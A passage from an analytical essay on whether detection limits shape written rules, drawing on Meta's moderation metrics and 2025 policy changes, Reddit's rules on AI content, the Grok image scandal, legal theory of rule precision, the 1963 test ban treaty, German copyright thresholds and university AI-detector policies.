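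Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech was 80.5% at the end of 2019, but the share of hate speech it acted on may have been much smaller. Documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee, put that share at 3–5%, according to The Next Web (2021). ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* describes an engineer's estimate from mid-2019 that automated removals covered posts responsible for 2% of views of hate speech.

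Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, denied that the company had misrepresented its progress. He agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and argued that removals were too narrow a test because Facebook also showed doubtful posts to fewer people. He preferred prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to violating content. It had fallen by almost half over three quarters, to 0.05%. That drop is evidence of a real improvement, which the proactive rate alone could not have shown. But prevalence is an average, and the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, objected that it does not show how algorithms can expose some users to far more hate speech than others (Fortune, 2020).

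The rate is also easy to misunderstand. Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that over 95% of the hate speech "that we take down is done by an AI" (quoted by Feerst in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*). Someone who missed the words "that we take down" would think Facebook caught nearly all hate speech. The formula also doesn't show whether software or an employee made the decision, since it depends only on whether a user had reported the post.

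The difference Zuckerberg described in what AI can detect was partly a difference in how much people agree about the rule. People can largely agree on whether a picture shows a nipple, but Feerst expects even well-meaning civic groups to define hate speech differently.

Facebook invested heavily in detecting hate speech, even though nudity was easier to detect. This is compatible with the multitask model, because Facebook also published a figure for hate speech, and it was low. Rosen had said in 2018 that publishing the figures would push the company to improve faster. Detection of bullying also improved, from 16% in the first quarter of 2020 to almost 49% in the last. Schroepfer credits better training data and models that could analyze a comment together with the post it answered, and such tools may help with several kinds of abuse at once. The multitask model would predict neglect of work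 with no figure of its own, such as detecting hate speech in a language too small to affect the overall rate. Rosen acknowledged in 2018 that Facebook often lacked training data for less widely used languages.

Meta still publishes proactive rates for individual policies, but its headline figures are now prevalence and precision. When it raised its thresholds in 2025, it found a smaller share of content before users did, as it acknowledged in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). By the third quarter, Social Media Today reported a 20% drop in proactive detection of bullying. In December, Meta introduced its precision figure, which it said would "hold us accountable" for making fewer mistakes (Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025)). Like the proactive rate, precision doesn't count violations that nobody found.

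Meta still uses the older kind of figure where it is flattering. In March 2026 it announced that it had removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. It also said it would start using AI tools to help measure prevalence. If those tools miss the same violations as the classifiers that remove content, prevalence will look lower than it is.

Outside estimates can differ sharply from Meta's. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). Meta replied that its own data showed stable prevalence throughout 2025 (Ynet News, *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*). Both could be right if they define hate speech differently, especially since Meta relaxed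 its own rule in January 2025.

### From neglected work to missing rules

A drafter at the bank can write "the assistant must not exploit a customer's anxiety" in under a minute, before anyone has built a detector. Writing it takes almost no time away from other rules. The multitask model depends on attention being scarce, so it gives good reason to expect that the bank will neglect this rule, but little reason to expect that the bank will never write it.

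Holmstrom and Milgrom's predictions about written terms are different. The remodeling contract leaves out a clause that would be easy to measure in order to protect qualities that are hard to measure. They also expect more bans where an employee's main work is hard to measure. Many offices forbid personal phone calls, partly, they suggest, because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. They show that an employer may sensibly forbid a more valuable activity while allowing a less valuable one, if the more valuable one is more likely to take up too much time. A deployer that reasoned this way would forbid its chatbot to discuss investments at all. The written policy would become blunter, but it would not have to drop any unmeasured aim.

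Measurability bias can remove an existing rule, then, only if keeping an unmeasured rule causes the organization trouble. Audits could do this. An auditor who asks for evidence that the bank follows each of its rules gives the bank a reason to delete the rules it has no evidence for. A regulator who holds companies to their published promises creates the same incentive, and a cautious lawyer might delete the sentence about anxiety before anyone asks about it.

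An audit of Facebook's metrics for the last quarter of 2021 (Meta, 2022) examined whether the company had fairly stated figures such as prevalence and the proactive rate under specified criteria. This kind of audit presses a company to report its published figures fairly, but gives it little reason to drop a rule for which it publishes no figure, because the auditor has nothing to check.

Dashboards create a milder pressure. If managers review a page with one row for each rule, an empty row looks like unfinished work, and the team may prefer to merge that rule into one that has a number. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (Rosen, 2021) covered 12 policies on Facebook and 10 on Instagram. A rule can stay in place despite a bad number, however. Facebook published low proactive rates for hate speech and bullying, and kept both rules. Users could still report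 violations, and dropping either rule would have caused an outcry. Neither consideration would stop a bank from quietly deleting its sentence about anxiety.

Drafters would feel the most pressure to change a rule's wording if the organization judged them by the resulting figures. Writing an unmeasured rule takes little work, but so does narrowing a measured one, which is much easier than building a better classifier. The bank in the earlier example cut its count of missed violations partly by redefining a violation. If the people who chose the new wording also received a bonus for the lower count, the number would be open to the kind of corruption Campbell described. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests giving the easily measured tasks to one employee and the others to someone else. The bank could reward its engineers for recall and precision while paying its drafters a fixed salary.

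Exceptions are the part of a rule most exposed to these pressures, because each one can require another detector. Feerst describes a platform that forbids nipples except in breastfeeding. The platform might block a picture only when its software is more than 95% confident that the picture contains a nipple and more than 80% confident that it contains no baby. The exception takes a few words to write, but the platform then has to detect babies as well. A drafter who must show that the whole rule works therefore has a reason to leave the exception out.

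A company can also change its aims before it changes its measures. Meta relaxed some of its rules in January 2025, eleven months before it first published global precision figures.

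## The view that rules come from law, money and values

On this view, law, money and values determine an organization's rules, and its ability to detect violations does not. An organization will write a rule even if it has no detector, and a detector makes no difference if the organization does not want to act. Meta changed its rules before its measures, as one would expect if this view were correct.

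### Why platforms moderate at all

American law leaves platforms largely free to choose their own rules. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives them broad immunity from liability for what their users post, so Klonick asked the people who built the early moderation systems why they had moderated content at all. She found three reasons: a belief in free speech, a sense of corporate responsibility, and the need to meet users' expectations. She considers money the main reason for removing obscene and violent material. Platforms lose activity and trust if they remove too much, but if they leave up too much, users become uncomfortable, spend less time there and see fewer advertisements.

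Some early decisions are hard to explain by what reviewers could detect. In December 2006, a video of Saddam Hussein's hanging and another of his corpse in the morgue appeared on YouTube. Both broke the site's guidelines, and reviewers could easily recognize what each showed. Nicole Wong's team kept the video of the hanging for its historical value and removed the one of the corpse as gratuitous violence.

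Twitter in its early years had few rules and no internal process for reviewing and removing posts. It could have paid people to review posts, as Facebook and YouTube did at the time. Its leaders chose not to, partly on principle and partly because they thought a reputation for defending users' speech attracted people to the service. Criticism of Twitter grew after a wave of harassment against women in the video game industry, and led the company to broaden its rules in 2015. Klonick also describes unhappy users leaving for other platforms.

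Governments can change what a platform removes without changing its general rules. In 2006 Thailand threatened to block YouTube over twenty videos, some of which showed the king with feet on his head, which was a crime there. Wong at first saw just a silly edited picture. After she visited Thailand and saw how much people revered the king, she and her colleagues blocked the videos there, except for those criticizing the military. When Turkey objected to videos insulting Atatürk, the founder of the modern state, Google blocked only those it judged illegal under Turkish law, and only in Turkey. Turkey later demanded that Google block them worldwide, and cut off YouTube when Google refused.

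Law can also lead a company to automate. Meta restricted over 84.6 million items under local laws in the second half of 2024. More than 84 million of them were gambling content in Indonesia, one of a few countries where the law obliges Meta to restrict content automatically.

Klonick's account of motives depends heavily on the memories of former executives, who may remember their principles more readily than their practical compromises. The motives are also too general to explain the rules' exact wording. An advertiser's dislike of violence gives Facebook a reason to ban threats, but not to count times, places, methods and targets.

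One Facebook rule fits both views. By 2012, the company allowed attacks on institutions, including countries and religions, but removed attacks on the people who belonged to them. For example, it allowed "I hate Islam" but removed "I hate Muslims." The rule protects criticism of ideas, which is a free speech value, and a reviewer can apply it by checking what the sentence attacks.

### Reddit's rules on AI-generated content

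Reddit provides a better test, because its communities began writing rules about AI-generated content when nobody had a reliable way to detect it. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) collected information on more than 300,000 subreddits and compared the rules that 227,737 of them had in July 2023 and November 2024. The researchers used a language model to identify the rules that governed AI, after refining its instructions until its labels closely matched their own.

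| | July 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All subreddits with any rules | 66,505 (29.2%) | 71,862 (31.6%) |
| All subreddits with AI rules | 1,348 (0.6%) | 2,808 (1.2%) |
| Largest 1% with any rules | 2,139 (93.9%) | 2,197 (96.4%) |
| Largest 1% with AI rules | 192 (8.4%) | 390 (17.1%) |

The number of subreddits with AI rules more than doubled, while the number with any rules grew by 8%. AI rules were still rare, and some communities may have held back because they could not enforce them. But the largest communities, which have the most posts to check, were the most likely to adopt them. Communities about art or celebrities were also more likely than others to have AI rules, while those offering social support were less likely.

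In an early version of the analysis, researchers sorted 4,150 AI rules by their stated reasons. Low quality appeared in about 17% of the rules, low effort in 11%, inauthenticity in 10%, and ethical objections in only 2%. At least four in ten contained none of the eleven kinds of reason the researchers identified. None of the eleven was about how easily moderators could spot AI content, although a moderator would have little reason to mention that in a public rule.

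*Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes r/aianimeart, which requires every submission to be AI-generated, and r/aiArt, which forbids users to question whether someone made an image with AI. Moderators of these communities have much the same detection tools as moderators who ban AI art, so the tools cannot explain why their rules differ.

Lloyd and colleagues heard fuller explanations when they interviewed fifteen moderators in the summer of 2023. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts said the community existed so that writers could practice, which they would not do if ChatGPT wrote their stories. Moderators of r/AskHistorians and r/explainlikeimfive worried about convincing but false answers. Others feared that AI would help people run spam and influence campaigns.

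Moderators enforced their bans by looking for rough signs, such as repetitive phrasing, factual errors, a sudden change in a user's prose, or a style that did not fit the community. Six of the fifteen moderators pasted suspicious posts into detection software, but one found that a tool labeled every poem as AI-generated. Moderators were wary of accusing innocent people, and one said they might have to watch a user for a while before deciding on a ban. Lloyd and colleagues warn that the rough signs may also be biased against some people, such as non-native English speakers. Detecting AI-generated content by eye has remained difficult since. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines r/RealOrAI, where members pool their judgments about whether images, videos and audio clips are real.

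Seven moderators reported that AI content had decreased after they introduced rules. A rule can influence people who are willing to follow it, even if moderators would never catch them breaking it. It has less effect on others, and a moderator of r/explainlikeimfive pointed out that bots do not read rules. Nobody independently checked the reported decrease, and the researchers had deliberately recruited moderators from communities that restricted AI content.

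In some communities, values explain why there is a rule about AI, and the difficulty of detection helps explain why it is so strict. The r/CryptoCurrency community at first allowed users to write part of a post with AI if they disclosed it. Many didn't, quality fell, and the community voted for a ban. With a reliable detector, it might have kept allowing disclosed use and punished only the users who hid it. r/WritingPrompts bans AI entirely, so its moderators don't have to decide how much help from AI is too much.

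Large platforms have mostly extended their existing rules to AI-generated content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that they forbid such content when it breaks one of those rules, whatever part AI played in making it. Five platforms, including Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, explained how they detect these violations. A platform can evidently publish a ban without explaining how it will enforce it, though the platforms that gave no explanation may still have detectors.

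### The Grok image scandal

In January 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced a scandal because its chatbot Grok had let people create sexualized images of real people without their consent. An obvious defense would have been that such requests are hard to tell apart from permitted ones. Dave Willner, who drafted Facebook's first detailed rulebook, tested that defense by building a classifier for requests to undress or sexualize real people.

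In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) reports that it took him about an hour to build a working version of a classifier for requests to alter existing images of real people. He spent half the time on a first draft and half on difficult cases, using real examples from X, where people were making these requests. The classifier does not cover requests for new images of fictional characters, so a company could use it without blocking all sexual content. Willner concludes that platforms that fail to prevent this harm have decided not to.

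Willner has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since he co-founded Zentropi, which sells such tools. He had not tested the classifier on a second dataset, and expected it to be somewhat less accurate there. He says it performs well but gives no recall or false positive rate. He also observes that users were making little effort to disguise their requests. They would probably start disguising them if a filter blocked them.

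xAI's conduct is better evidence that the obstacle was a lack of will. According to Willner, the company did essentially nothing until forced, and then blocked the requests only where the law required it. To block them anywhere, xAI must have had some way to recognize them, even if a crude one, and it would have worked as well in countries with weaker laws.

The argument works best for violations that people can easily agree on. Willner accepts that a model may be unable to apply a rule against content that "feels creepy", so a company may fail to enforce such a rule despite wanting to. The Grok case is also better evidence about how companies enforce rules than about how they word them, since a company can leave a ban in its usage policy while doing little to prevent violations.

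### Meta's changes of January 2025

Meta's changes are harder to interpret because they covered both rules and enforcement. In the video *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) gave both political and technical reasons for them.

Zuckerberg called the recent elections a "cultural tipping point" toward speech, and said that Meta's restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". He also promised to work with President-elect Donald Trump against foreign governments that wanted more censorship. When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to Trump's past threats, he replied, "Probably, yeah," according to PolitiFact. Three people who asked for anonymity told the New York Times that Zuckerberg had signaled to Trump's advisers at a meeting that he would not obstruct Trump's agenda, according to reporting quoted by The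 UnPopulist.

The speed of the change also suggests that politics mattered. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* expresses concern that Meta announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". A company fitting new wording to its classifiers would probably take time to test it first, as YouTube does.

But Zuckerberg also blamed the classifiers. "The problem is that the filters make mistakes," he said, adding that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. He acknowledged that requiring more confidence before removal meant Meta would "catch less bad stuff". Meta later estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when it was removing millions of items a day. It audited its automated systems and turned off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on them.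 It also began requiring several layers of review before some removals.

Some of Meta's critics accepted that the errors were real. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes, and cited reports that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. It said it supported moves toward free expression whatever their political motive (EFF, 2025). EFF later condemned the changes that allowed more anti-LGBTQ+ speech, but still called the changes to enforcement positive in theory.

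Classifier error explains Meta's enforcement changes much better than it explains the new wording. Ortutay (2025), in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*, reports that the revised rules let users allege that people are mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. Other slurs and Holocaust denial remained forbidden. To apply the new permission, a classifier has to recognize both the insult and its basis, which is no easier than recognizing the insult alone. Meta also deleted a sentence that explained the ban by saying that hate speech creates intimidation and may promote offline violence. Deleting it would not have made violations easier to detect.

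Classifier errors could also explain the new wording, since fewer restrictions leave fewer chances to make a mistake, and Zuckerberg did say he wanted simpler policies. If errors were the reason, though, Meta would probably reconsider the wording as its classifiers improve. Meta credits large language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook in the first half of 2026. Its integrity reports of December 2025 and March 2026 describe more advanced AI for enforcement, but neither announces a return to the earlier hate speech rules. This is at most weak evidence against the error explanation, because the errors have continued. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's AI was still deleting accounts by mistake in July.

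Politics and cost may also have affected enforcement. Ben Leiner, a lecturer at the University of Virginia, told Ortutay that the policy change was a way to win favor with the new administration while spending less on moderation. Engadget reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million hateful posts in early 2025, the fewest since 2018, but either looser rules or weaker enforcement would reduce that number. Spam removals also fell, from 730 million to 366 million in a quarter. Spam had little to do with the political dispute, so this drop may reflect a broader reduction in automated removal, though the amount of spam can also vary.

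### Rules written for show

Someone who thinks detection sets the rules can reply that many of these rules are only for show. A company can publish a ban to please regulators or advertisers and never try to enforce it, so a list of its published rules would reveal what it wants people to think it forbids. On this argument, the rules that matter are the ones an organization backs with detailed instructions, paid staff and penalties, and these will tend to be the rules it can detect people breaking.

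Outsiders cannot easily tell how detailed a rule is, because the internal rules are more detailed than the public ones. A one-line public ban might have pages of internal instructions behind it or none.

Staff and penalties are easier to observe on Reddit. The r/WritingPrompts community threatens to ban anyone who uses AI, and an r/AskHistorians moderator described having to read suspicious answers in full, which takes far longer than generating them. Volunteers who do this work are serious about enforcing the rule, but they have no advertisers to impress, so their behavior is a weak guide to what a company would do.

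Meta's choices in 2025 partly support the reply. It kept its filters for violations including terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, but left others, including bullying, to user reports. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, objected that most of the harm is done before anyone reviews a report. Software is poor at finding bullying, so the difficulty of detection may have influenced which rules lost their filters. But Meta's priorities also follow the law, and fraud, which it kept filtering for, can be hard to recognize too.

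How accurate a detector has to be depends partly on whom the company wants to protect. Meta said it would continue to hide bullying from teenagers without waiting for a report. It therefore had a detector it was willing to use, and it accepted more mistakes to protect teenagers than it would accept for adults.

Fewer people may soon be available to enforce difficult rules. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* describes Meta's announcement in May 2026 that it would cut 8,000 jobs, some in teams that handle harmful content. It also describes reports from the next month that Meta planned to replace 90% of its content moderation with AI. If Meta does so, few people will be left to enforce the rules its software cannot apply.

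## The view that enforceable rules are better rules

If Meta replaces most of its moderators, it will have to decide what to do with the rules its software cannot apply. Defenders of enforceable rules would advise Meta to rewrite those rules so the software can apply them, and would call that good drafting. Lawmakers have long faced the same choice, and legal scholars have worked out in some detail when the benefits of a precise rule outweigh its faults.

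### The price of precision

Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, separates three qualities a drafter might want in a rule. A transparent rule uses words that everyone understands the same way. An accessible rule is easy to apply to a particular case. A congruent rule produces the results its author intended. Diver's example is a regulator who wants airline pilots to retire once the risk of letting them keep flying outweighs the cost of replacing them.

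| Possible rule | Transparent? | Accessible? | Congruent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly after their sixtieth birthday | Yes | Yes | Poorly: it grounds safe pilots and may keep unsafe ones |
| Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | No | Less than it looks, since judging the risk may take many inquiries | On paper, but people will apply it differently |
| Nobody may fly whose age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and so on match the entries in a set of tables | Yes | No | Perhaps |

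American regulators chose the first version in 1959. Adding exceptions would not fix it. An exemption for "reasonably healthy" pilots would bring back the vagueness, and an exemption for pilots who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes would test the wrong thing.

Diver suggests measuring the three qualities with an experiment in which a sample of people apply the rule to hypothetical cases. Their agreement with one another measures transparency, their agreement with the drafter's intended answers measures congruence, and the time they take measures accessibility. Companies run part of this experiment whenever several people label the same examples for a classifier. But a company that checks only whether its labelers agree will learn nothing about congruence, because labelers can agree perfectly about a useless rule, such as Diver's ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel.

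Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated precision as an economic choice, and Diver loosely adapted their list of costs. Precision affects how many people comply, how often the rule gives the wrong result, how much it costs to write and how much it costs to apply. Kaplow concentrated on the last two. A rule costs more to write because its author has to work out the answers in advance, and a standard costs more to apply because someone has to work them out in each case. Without the cost of mistakes, the number of cases at which a rule becomes cheaper is:

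(cost of writing the rule − cost of writing the standard) ÷ (cost per case of applying the standard − cost per case of applying the rule)

Suppose the invented bank spends $50,000 writing and testing a precise rule for its chatbot. A program could then apply the rule for 10 cents a message. A broad standard would cost only $2,000 to write, but people would have to apply it, at $2 a message. The rule would cost less in total after about 25,000 messages.

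| Messages checked | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $51,000 | $22,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $150,000 | $2,002,000 |

Counting the harm from mistakes can reverse this result. The bank's narrow rule permitted 600 harmful messages that the broad standard had forbidden. If human reviewers would have caught all 600, the standard is worth its extra cost when the average message does more than about $3,100 of harm. A message that persuades an indebted customer to take out another loan could plausibly do that much.

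Diver found some support for the link between the number of cases and the precision of rules. Of four federal agencies he had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the most cases and the clearest standard for setting penalties. He also expected precise rules for offenses that are easy to conceal, and flexible ones where a mistake is very serious, as with the death penalty.

Diver expected an agency's internal instructions to be vaguer than its public rules, because its staff have similar training and work under close supervision. He made an exception for large, scattered enforcement staffs, who are hard to control. Facebook's reviewers fit that description better, and its internal rulebook was far more detailed than its public standards, which is consistent with Diver's exception.

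Kaplow also separates the timing of a decision from its complexity. A rule written in advance can be intricate, like the pilot tables, and a standard can be simple. So an organization that wants a rule its software can apply need not choose a crude one. A program can consult a long table with very little computation, though a person trying to obey the table still has to understand it.

### Punishing the unlucky

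Another argument for enforceable rules is that they are fairer. In *Bending the Rules*, a study of Facebook's hate speech policy, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) give the usual argument that rules hold everyone to the same requirements, whereas sympathy, dislike or politics may influence someone applying a standard. They also quote Justice Antonin Scalia, who thought a bad rule is sometimes better than none.

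Even a clear rule can be unfair if nobody can detect most violations. Suppose 100 students use AI on an essay despite a ban, and their teacher catches five. Only those five fail, though all 100 broke the rule. The students who obeyed the ban may also get lower marks than the 95 who were not caught.

Harsher penalties make the inequality worse. As Diver notes, a penalty that deters has to account for how likely people think they are to be caught. If breaking a rule is worth $100 to someone and the chance of punishment is one in twenty, the fine has to exceed $2,000. The few people who are caught then pay a larger fine because so many others escape. If the detector also makes false accusations, some of the people fined did nothing wrong.

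This is a good argument against punishing people under a rule that is almost impossible to enforce, but a weaker argument for deleting the rule. If a platform stopped forbidding bullying because it caught few bullies, it would treat all bullies equally, but their victims would have no rule to appeal to. An organization can also keep a rule and respond gently to violations, for example by correcting a chatbot's reply instead of punishing anyone. The fairness argument is strongest when the penalty is serious and the evidence comes from an unreliable detector.

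### Nuclear tests underground

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a clear example of a rule limited to what its drafters could detect. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. They left underground tests legal unless radioactive debris crossed a border. In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) explained that the treaty prohibited "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police".

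The difficulty was telling an underground explosion from an earthquake. According to a history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, experts from eight countries in 1958 proposed a network of 170 to 180 control posts on land and ten on ships. They accepted that inspectors would still have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. American tests then showed that the recommended methods worked less well than the experts had believed, and that reliable monitoring of tremors below 4.75 on the Richter scale needed more research.

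The argument was partly about how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviet Union would allow no more than three on its territory, and the United States eventually said it could accept seven. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed banning tests only where both sides thought they could police a ban with their existing systems. After eight years of effort, negotiators finished the treaty within ten days.

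Weak detection led the drafters to permit underground tests, but it also made one part of the treaty stricter. The treaty bans "any other nuclear explosion" in the three environments, including explosions for peaceful purposes. George Ball, the acting secretary of state, explained that peaceful explosions were banned because they were difficult to tell from weapons tests without further controls.

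Detection was only one reason for the gap. The Soviet Union maintained that countries could already detect tests without international inspection, so the two sides disagreed about how well detectors worked as well as about admitting foreign inspectors. Underground testing was also useful to the United States, and Kennedy assured senators that it would continue and help maintain the country's arsenal. A perfect seismograph would have removed his stated objection to a full ban, but the military might still have objected.

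The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judged that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race because it allowed underground testing. He thought it did help slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. The treaty also reduced fallout, which had caused much of the public alarm.

The drafters acknowledged the gap in the text. Article I states that the limit does not prejudice a later treaty banning all tests, "including all such explosions underground", and that the parties seek to conclude one. This gave other governments something to challenge. In 1988 six countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, proposed extending the ban to every environment, and enough others supported them to force a conference in January 1991. But they couldn't close the gap, because the United States made clear that it would block any amendment.

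### Fifteen seconds of a song

Germany's copyright law for online platforms contains limits that a filter can measure. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive made platforms liable for what their users upload, and blocking works that rights holders have identified is part of how platforms can avoid that liability. As with YouTube's Content ID, a filter's match does not show whether the copying is lawful.

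The drafters of the German law acknowledged this openly. The German music industry association's comments on an earlier draft (BVMI, 2020) list a section headed "Maschinell nicht überprüfbare gesetzlich erlaubte Nutzungen", or legally permitted uses that a machine cannot check. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung des Urheberrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2021), then introduced a category of "presumably permitted" uses to avoid disproportionate blocking by automated systems. A platform must generally leave such an upload online until it has settled any complaint.

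CircleID's *New German Legislation Provides Copyright Related Internet Platform Obligations* (2022) sets out the conditions. The upload must use less than half of the original work, except that it may use a whole image. It must combine the borrowed part with other content. And the use must either be minor or carry the user's own statement that the law permits it. A minor use earns no significant revenue and stays within these limits:

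- 15 seconds of audio or video
- 160 characters of text
- 125 kilobytes for an image

The uploads in this table are invented, and none of them earns money.

| Upload | Under half the work | Combined with other content | Minor, or marked as permitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A review that plays 12 seconds of a song | Yes | Yes | Minor | Stays up for now |
| A parody using 40 seconds, which the user marks as permitted | Yes | Yes | Marked | Stays up for now |
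| The same parody, unmarked | Yes | Yes | Neither | The filter may block it |
| 12 seconds of the song and nothing else | Yes | No | Minor | The filter may block it |

The parody is equally lawful in both rows. The numbers affect only what happens before a person has looked at it. The law provisionally presumes that minor uses fall under an existing exception, such as quotation or parody, and a rights holder can rebut the presumption. In written evidence to parliament, the legal scholar Specht-Riemenschneider stressed that this is not a general permission for minor uses. If an upload is doing serious economic damage, a trusted rights holder can have it taken down before the decision.

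The filter's limits determined the form of the law's rules, but not the numbers in them. Reda, a critic of upload filters, complained that the government had sharply reduced some thresholds since its October 2020 draft, cutting the limit for text from 1,000 characters to 160. A change in software is unlikely to explain the reduction, which took only a few months, because a filter can apply either limit equally easily. The final figures look much more like a compromise between users and rights holders. A filter also cannot check every condition in the law by comparing files, since whether revenue is significant depends on facts outside the upload.

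Because the bill stated the limits, people could argue about them. Reda warned that platforms would still block lawful uploads containing half or more of a work, such as a private performance of classical music that is out of copyright. Frey, another expert witness, thought the presumption was a proportionate compromise but the text limit was too low, and wanted changes for live sports broadcasts. A Deutscher Bundestag paper described the thresholds as insufficiently justified and called for continuing independent review. Parliament passed the act in May 2021. *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect* reports that the EU's highest court upheld the directive's blocking duty the following April. The court accepted that the duty limits users' freedom of expression, but held that its safeguards justified the limitation.

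### Students and AI-text detectors

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, universities could forbid students to use AI, but they could not reliably tell who had used it. In January 2023, OpenAI released a detector that recognized 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing in the company's own tests. OpenAI withdrew it that July. *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated.

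Even a much lower error rate can be too high. In August 2023, Vanderbilt University switched off the AI detector from Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and calculated that a 1% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them.

Some newer detectors are far better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that one commercial tool, Pangram, made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages. That result weakens the case for any policy based only on detectors' 2023 error rates. But even a perfect text detector could not enforce a ban on every use of AI. A student who asks a chatbot for an argument and then writes the essay unaided may leave no trace of the chatbot in the text.

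The University of Sydney responded by dividing assessments into two lanes. In secure assessments, such as supervised exams, teachers can restrict AI and check that students comply. In open assessments, such as essays written at home, students may use it. The policy drops a ban that teachers could not enforce and relies on supervised assessments to establish what students can do unaided. Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, gave similar advice in *Enacting Assessment Reform in a Time of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes how universities can place secure assessments across a degree, within each subject, or both.

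Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk Is Cheap*, provide the theory behind such policies. They distinguish discursive changes, which tell students what they may do, from structural changes, which alter the task itself. A traffic-light label on an essay is discursive, because a student working at home can ignore it. Adding a supervised conversation about the essay is structural. Discursive rules may still help. Several Reddit moderators reported less AI content after introducing bans they could barely enforce. But a degree certifies what each graduate can do, so a university needs more than a general fall in cheating.

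It is unclear whether Sydney would restore its bans if it had a perfect detector. The university also wants students to learn to use AI well, which is a reason to allow AI in some assignments no matter how good detection becomes.

### People who walk the line

The obvious objection to all these limits is that they fall in the wrong place. A sixteenth second of music does no special harm, and a healthy pilot does not become dangerous just by reaching an age limit. Keydar and colleagues add that clear boundaries let people "walk the line", while the uncertainty of a standard may deter them from going near it. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, likewise observes that people devise schemes to get around simple rules. Someone who knew Facebook's old test for threats could name a victim and a method but stay within the rules by leaving out the time and place.

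Standards also give wrong results, though. Diver answers that a more transparent rule may replace mistakes in applying the law with mistakes in specifying it. The precise rule should therefore be compared with what forty reviewers would actually do with the vague one. Uncertainty also deters people who have done nothing wrong. A student who does not know whether a spelling checker counts as "inappropriate assistance" may avoid a tool that the university would allow.

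Precise rules can also be expensive to defend. Arbitrary lines attract requests for exemptions, and Diver warns that processing these may use up many of the resources the rule was meant to save. An organization with millions of cases could need a large staff even if only a small share were appealed, so Kaplow's calculation has to include the cost of appeals.

Whether a rule that a classifier can apply is better than one it cannot depends on how many cases there are, how similar they are, and what happens in the cases the rule gets wrong. The organization writing the rule has some control over the last of these, because it can protect people in other ways in cases the rule does not cover.

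### Open and silent adaptation

In all three cases, the drafters stated where the rule stopped and used other measures for what it didn't cover. Kennedy promised further work on detecting tests and said the United States would be ready to resume atmospheric testing if others did. Germany provided a complaints procedure. Sydney kept supervised exams. Because outsiders knew what gaps these measures were meant to fill, they could argue that the measures were inadequate.

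The bank narrowed its ban on harmful financial advice to a ban on messages that recommend a stock. If it published only the new wording, it adapted silently. A customer whom the chatbot talked into a loan would find no rule against it and no sign that one had existed. The bank could still have staff read a sample of conversations about debt, but nobody outside would know to ask whether it did, and a manager looking for savings could end these reviews without breaking any commitment.

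An open version would keep the broad aim in the policy, state that the automatic check covers only stock recommendations, and explain how the bank checks for everything else the policy covers. This carries little risk when the rule governs the bank's own chatbot, which will not search for the gap. It is riskier when the rule governs hostile users, because describing what a filter misses shows them how to get past it. In that case, the company could disclose the details to an auditor or regulator and tell the public only that part of the rule depends on other checks.

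An organization can publish a precise rule without being open about how it detects violations. Keydar and colleagues argue that Facebook's written policy became more rule-like over the years, while its AI enforcement became more flexible and harder to predict, like a standard. A user could read exactly what the company prohibited and still not know what its software would remove.

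## The view that policy-reading classifiers remove the limit

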